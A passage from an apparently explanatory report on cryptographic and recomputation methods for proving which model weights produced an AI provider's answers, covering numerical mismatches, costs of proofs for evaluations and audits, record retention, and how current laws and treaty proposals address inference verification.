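Keeping conversations for years may conflict with promises to delete them. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers choose no retention, while Google's standard period is 90 days. The customer could store the records instead. They already have the request and the answer, and the provider could give them the hidden prompt and seed in encrypted form. Song's design already does something similar with hidden reasoning, which the customer returns in encrypted form with the next request.

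#### Which arithmetic the proof covers

Numerical compatibility is a bigger obstacle than storage, because a prover for an integer version of a model usually can't prove an answer from the floating-point version. In Lim and Yong's tests, the two versions ranked the same token highest at only about 85% of 334,705 positions in Wikipedia text. They add that even a successful proof of the integer version would not show that the earlier floating-point run took place.

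The provider can avoid this mismatch by serving the integer version from the start. It could also prove floating-point steps directly if a method such as FlashProve-Next eventually works on large models. Otherwise it will have to settle disputes by exact recomputation in a place both sides accept.

Short answers need an extra check because a 4-bit copy of the model can often produce the same ones. In the DiFR tests, 4-bit copies chose the same token as the verifier at 92% or 93% of positions. At 92%, a one-token answer would usually match the original model's, but a 50-token reply would match only about 1.5% of the time. A provider could therefore answer yes-or-no questions with the 4-bit copy and later prove most of those answers with the right weights. To prevent this, the provider would have to commit to some activations along with each answer, and the verifier would have to be able to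 reproduce them exactly.

An ordinary hash of the weights identifies the file, but provers need commitments in their own formats. Solberg has a registry publish Sable's weight commitment together with a digest of the tables, scales and other constants that define the integer version. When a better prover appears, anyone can compute a new commitment for open weights, but the provider of a closed model would need to prove that the old and new commitments are to the same model. Song uses a one-time setup proof to connect the served weights with the form his prover uses. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this proof took an hour on a consumer GPU.

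A provider can also refuse to prove an answer or claim to have lost the records. Lim and Yong leave the penalty to whoever runs the service. A contract should count a missing record as a failed check, or dishonest providers will claim to have lost the records of the answers they cheated on.

Signed commitments add little enough overhead to introduce now, and they keep a provider from changing its account later. But nobody can yet be sure that a proof will ever be possible for a large closed model that uses floating-point arithmetic, so the provider should also keep what it needs for an exact rerun.

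### Where a full proof is affordable now

Evaluations are a good use of full proofs because one result can inform many customers. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed packaging proofs of a model's outputs on a test set into an attestation that users can check. At Sable's measured speed, proving a thousand test conversations of 4,096 tokens each would take 26 hours on one GPU and cost $64.

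FlashProve suits multiple-choice tests well because its default proof checks a single token, and the answer to each question can be a single letter. At the prover's full speed, a thousand questions would take about 2.6 hours after setup and cost $6.50 at the GPU rental price that Solberg assumes. The weights would stay secret. But the score would apply only to the integer version of the model, which Song says is derived from 4-bit weights, so a provider that serves an 8-bit model couldn't claim the score for that model.

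Audits of companies that host open-weight models, the use Solberg recommends for Sable, also require little enough computation to be practical. Auditors can reduce the proving time per answer by proving several answers together. Lim and Yong combined twelve short requests to a 1.1-billion-parameter model and proved a sample of the blocks in 182 seconds, 6.5 times faster than with separate proofs. However, all twelve requests shared one random sample of blocks, so an unlucky sample could miss errors in all of them.

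A proof can also be worthwhile for a single decision. A public agency that used an integer version of an open-weight model to assess a grant application could prove a 16,384-token assessment for 28 cents. Sable requires the verifier to see the whole input, but an appeal board would probably want to see it anyway.

### What laws and agreements ask for

The compute rules that Ansari surveys don't require evidence about individual answers. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations until it was revoked in January 2025, and Britain's emerging code is not statutory. Ansari lists all three as not covering inference. Ansari's earlier study of hardware reports that the EU, the US and Britain all rely on developers' own figures for training compute, without an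 independent technical check.

The EU Act requires developers of the models it covers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. As Ansari describes them, these duties don't require a provider to show a customer which weights produced an answer. Ansari also writes that no regulatory framework yet exists for compelling attestation in a form that protects users' privacy. However, the survey concentrates on compute thresholds and doesn't systematically cover audit standards, public procurement rules or industry accords, so such a requirement could exist in one of those.

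Security certificates are not this kind of evidence. Anthropic publishes several, including SOC 2 Type II and ISO 42001, but Ansari cites them in connection with customer identification and request logs, not model identity.

Proposals for international agreements go further, but mostly concern training. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, four include on-chip verification mechanisms, and four include cryptographic proofs of training. Three include rerunning declared workloads, a method that could also apply to inference. The proposals come from researchers and advocates and are not binding.

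Even without a law, a customer can use a contract to require the provider to publish a hash of the weights, sign a record of each answer and keep the hidden settings for a stated period. The contract should also name who may rerun or prove a disputed answer, since the customer of a closed model can't do it alone.
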